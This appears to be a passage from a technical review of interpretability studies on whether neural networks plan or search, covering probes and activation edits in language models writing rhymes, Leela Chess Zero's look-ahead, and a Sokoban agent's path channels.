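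They also checked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own representation of the grid. They decoded this representation with a probe and worked out the best moves on it. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Some of this agreement is chance, since two of the four moves are often equally good. The result still suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

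The researchers then tried to change the model's moves by copying in activations from a run where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced all the layers together, at the tokens that describe the grid or the token just before the move. The study therefore shows that probes can decode information about upcoming moves, but not that the model uses what the probes found.

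In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) wanted a general probe for goal-directedness. They define a policy as goal-directed to the extent that it is more likely to be near-optimal for a randomly chosen reward than to be chosen at random. They generated 10,000 decision processes with ten states and four actions, solved half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. A simple classifier could often tell the solved policies from the random ones. The best clue was whether the policy stayed put in some state, which random policies did more often.

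For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced rewards with training losses. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on school maths problems, computing the loss on every token for some copies and on one random token per text for others. They meant the two losses to resemble dense and sparse rewards, because an agent with sparse rewards has to plan further ahead. A classifier trained to distinguish the two groups by their activations also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. It placed models trained on ten tokens per text between the two groups.

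So activations contain information about how a model was trained. But a loss on one random token doesn't reward anything that happens later in the text, so this training favors planning no more than training on every token does. The classifier may have detected only how much feedback each model received, which is weak evidence about goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach. Two systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different internal states, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, an astronaut flying to the Evening Star is flying to Venus, even if she doesn't know they are the same. To test the idea, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Probes trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance.

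Their conclusion that goals are not directly encoded goes further than this result supports. We could probably tell which task a network had learned by running it on examples of both, so the weights contain this information even though the probes failed to extract it. Xu and Rivera's classifier also read activations, not raw weights. The experiment does show that a failed probe is poor evidence that a goal is absent.

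### Planned words

To show that a network uses a representation of the future, researchers have to change that representation and see whether the output changes. Rhyming couplets are a popular test. Hanna and Ameisen describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found internal features that represented "rabbit" before the model wrote the word. Intervening on these features changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts such planning with improvisation, in which a model generates the line one token at a time and selects a rhyme only at the last word.

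Hanna and Ameisen look for two causal effects. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" only if the word after it is something like "accountant". They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. It had features for the planned word that were active before it chose the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features for the planned word by five made "an" more likely.

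To test whether the feature for "accountant" directly raises the logit for "an", the researchers boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, such as those for choosing the article. This is good evidence that the model uses a future word to choose the present one.

The same models planned less in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, and the 14-billion-parameter model then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The rest of the second line changed too, but it didn't prepare for the new rhyme. When they removed the last word from the new and original lines and had the steered model finish each one, it reached the new rhyme no more often from the new line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit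 planning, including backward planning, in 23 open models. The findings differ partly because the standards do. *What's the plan?* tests whether a planning representation affects the intermediate words, whereas Hanna and Ameisen also require those words to make the planned ending easier to reach.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a clear case of information that a model encodes but doesn't use. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. The probes worked well in the largest Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes in up to 63% of samples, though with only five pairs of prompts the true figure could be from about 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B,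 the same edit did almost nothing at any layer. These models switched only when the researchers edited the last word of the first line, which suggests that the models keep referring back to that word as they write.

In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. These heads copy information from the rhyme word to the line break, but that information may be only the sound the next line has to match, which is a fact about the line the model has just read. The experiment shows that the model stores and later uses a constraint on a future word, but not that it compared several possible endings and chose the best. The features for "accountant" and "rabbit" could also come from a learned association, without any comparison. All the open models in these studies are much weaker than the best models of late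 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models, so the strongest ones may well plan further ahead.

### Look-ahead in chess

Chess makes it easier to define what counts as the future. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, with the engine's tree search switched off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In each puzzle, they looked at the winning move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up.

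For every puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that made the network much less likely to choose the winning move. They then copied the resulting activations, one square at a time, into a run on the original board. In one of the later layers, copying the activations for the square where the follow-up move would land lowered the log-odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the squares directly involved in the first move or the change to the board, copying the most important other square lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. A probe also predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy.

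They found a single attention weight that often carries information from the square of the follow-up to the square of the first move. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The network therefore makes causal use of a future state. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, and some evidence that the network considers several lines of play. This is closer to search, but to call it search we would also need to know whether the network picks its move by scoring these lines and comparing the scores.

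Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. They decoded which move the same network favoured after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output didn't. The probe and the edits still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, though the results were somewhat weaker. The last layers had shifted towards safe moves, whereas the winning move was often a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the activations so that the network responded less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

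These puzzles make it harder to treat the network's logits as its estimates of how good each move is. The network also has a value head, which predicts the result of the game. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value head rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move to which the policy gave a higher probability. If we read the logits as soft Q-values, they rank the two moves in the opposite order. The researchers got the value head's ratings by running the network on the later positions, so this information may not have been available when the network selected its move. Still, the values we infer from the policy need not match the value head's predictions.

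Leela is also a real example of a network that learns to imitate a tree search. Training adjusts its move probabilities to match how often a search visits each move. On the overlooked puzzles, this search would have spent 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, so the network's mistakes came from imperfect imitation, not from the training target. Even if the network imitated the search perfectly and had the same policy, we would still need experiments like these to learn how it worked.

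### Competing plans in Sokoban

The closest thing to search over scored alternatives appears in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this network, which learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner. The network is recurrent and applies the same layers several times before each move.

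The network stores its plans in grids of activations that the researchers call path channels. A high activation at a square in the "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Editing the channels for boxes succeeded 86% of the time in making the agent take a different move that the researchers had chosen. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had earlier studied the same network using probes. For the agent's own movements, edits based on a probe from that study succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 53% for edits to the channels, because the probe had relied partly on activations that only correlate with the plan.

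The network builds a plan by starting path segments at the boxes and at the targets, then extending them square by square until they meet. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a segment and erase it, so another route can replace it. If two routes remain, they suppress each other until only the stronger one is left. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

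Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. The case for search is strong, since the network generates alternatives, discards some and selects among the rest. They found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks trained from different random seeds. It is less clear that the activations are scores on an explicitly represented objective, which the definition also requires. Training penalized the agent by 0.1 for each step, so activations that estimated future reward would be lower for longer routes, but these aren't. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer one.

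### What an edit to a value should change

To test whether a network chooses actions by computing soft Q-values, we would first have to find a candidate for the value of each possible next state without using the logits. For instance, we could train a probe to predict whether a partial solution will end in a correct answer. We could then edit this value and check whether the action probabilities change as the soft Bellman equations imply. If we raise the represented value of the state after action a by δ and the immediate rewards stay the same, the log-odds of a against every other action should rise by γδ/λ, and the odds among the other actions shouldn't change.

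The table applies this to a choice among three actions, with λ = 1 and no discounting. Each edit adds log 2, or 0.69, to one or more values.

| Edit | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Change in the value of the current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Raise the value after C | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 | +0.18 |
| Raise the value after A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.69 |

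The last column concerns earlier choices. If the network computes a state's value from the values of the states that follow, raising the value after C should also raise the odds of an earlier action that leads to the current state, by a factor of 1.2. Raising all three values should double those odds without changing the choice among A, B and C. A network that had memorized a value for each state could pass the test for the immediate choice, but editing one memorized value wouldn't affect earlier choices.

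The effect should also depend on the outcome rather than the action. If two actions lead to the same square of a maze, raising the value of that square should favour both. If we swap the controls and the agent knows it, the same edit should favour the opposite button. An edit that always favours the same button has changed a habit or a bias in the output. This part of the test is hard to run on plain text, where different tokens never lead to the same state, but it would work for a language model that moves through a maze or uses software.

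The edit has to come well before the output. Adding 0.69 to the final logit of C doubles its odds in any softmax model, even an untrained one, so that result would be uninformative. The check that Hanna and Ameisen made for "accountant" would help, because it distinguishes a direct effect on the output from one that passes through later steps of the computation. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since the researchers might have edited the wrong representation or damaged something else.

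The Sokoban agent would probably pass only part of this test. Its plans spread from the targets back to the boxes, and editing them changes its moves. But because competing routes suppress each other, a small boost to one of two similar routes could decide the choice almost completely, instead of shifting the log-odds by a fixed amount. The agent would also still prefer short routes, but this preference depends on which route connects first, which the soft Bellman equations don't describe.
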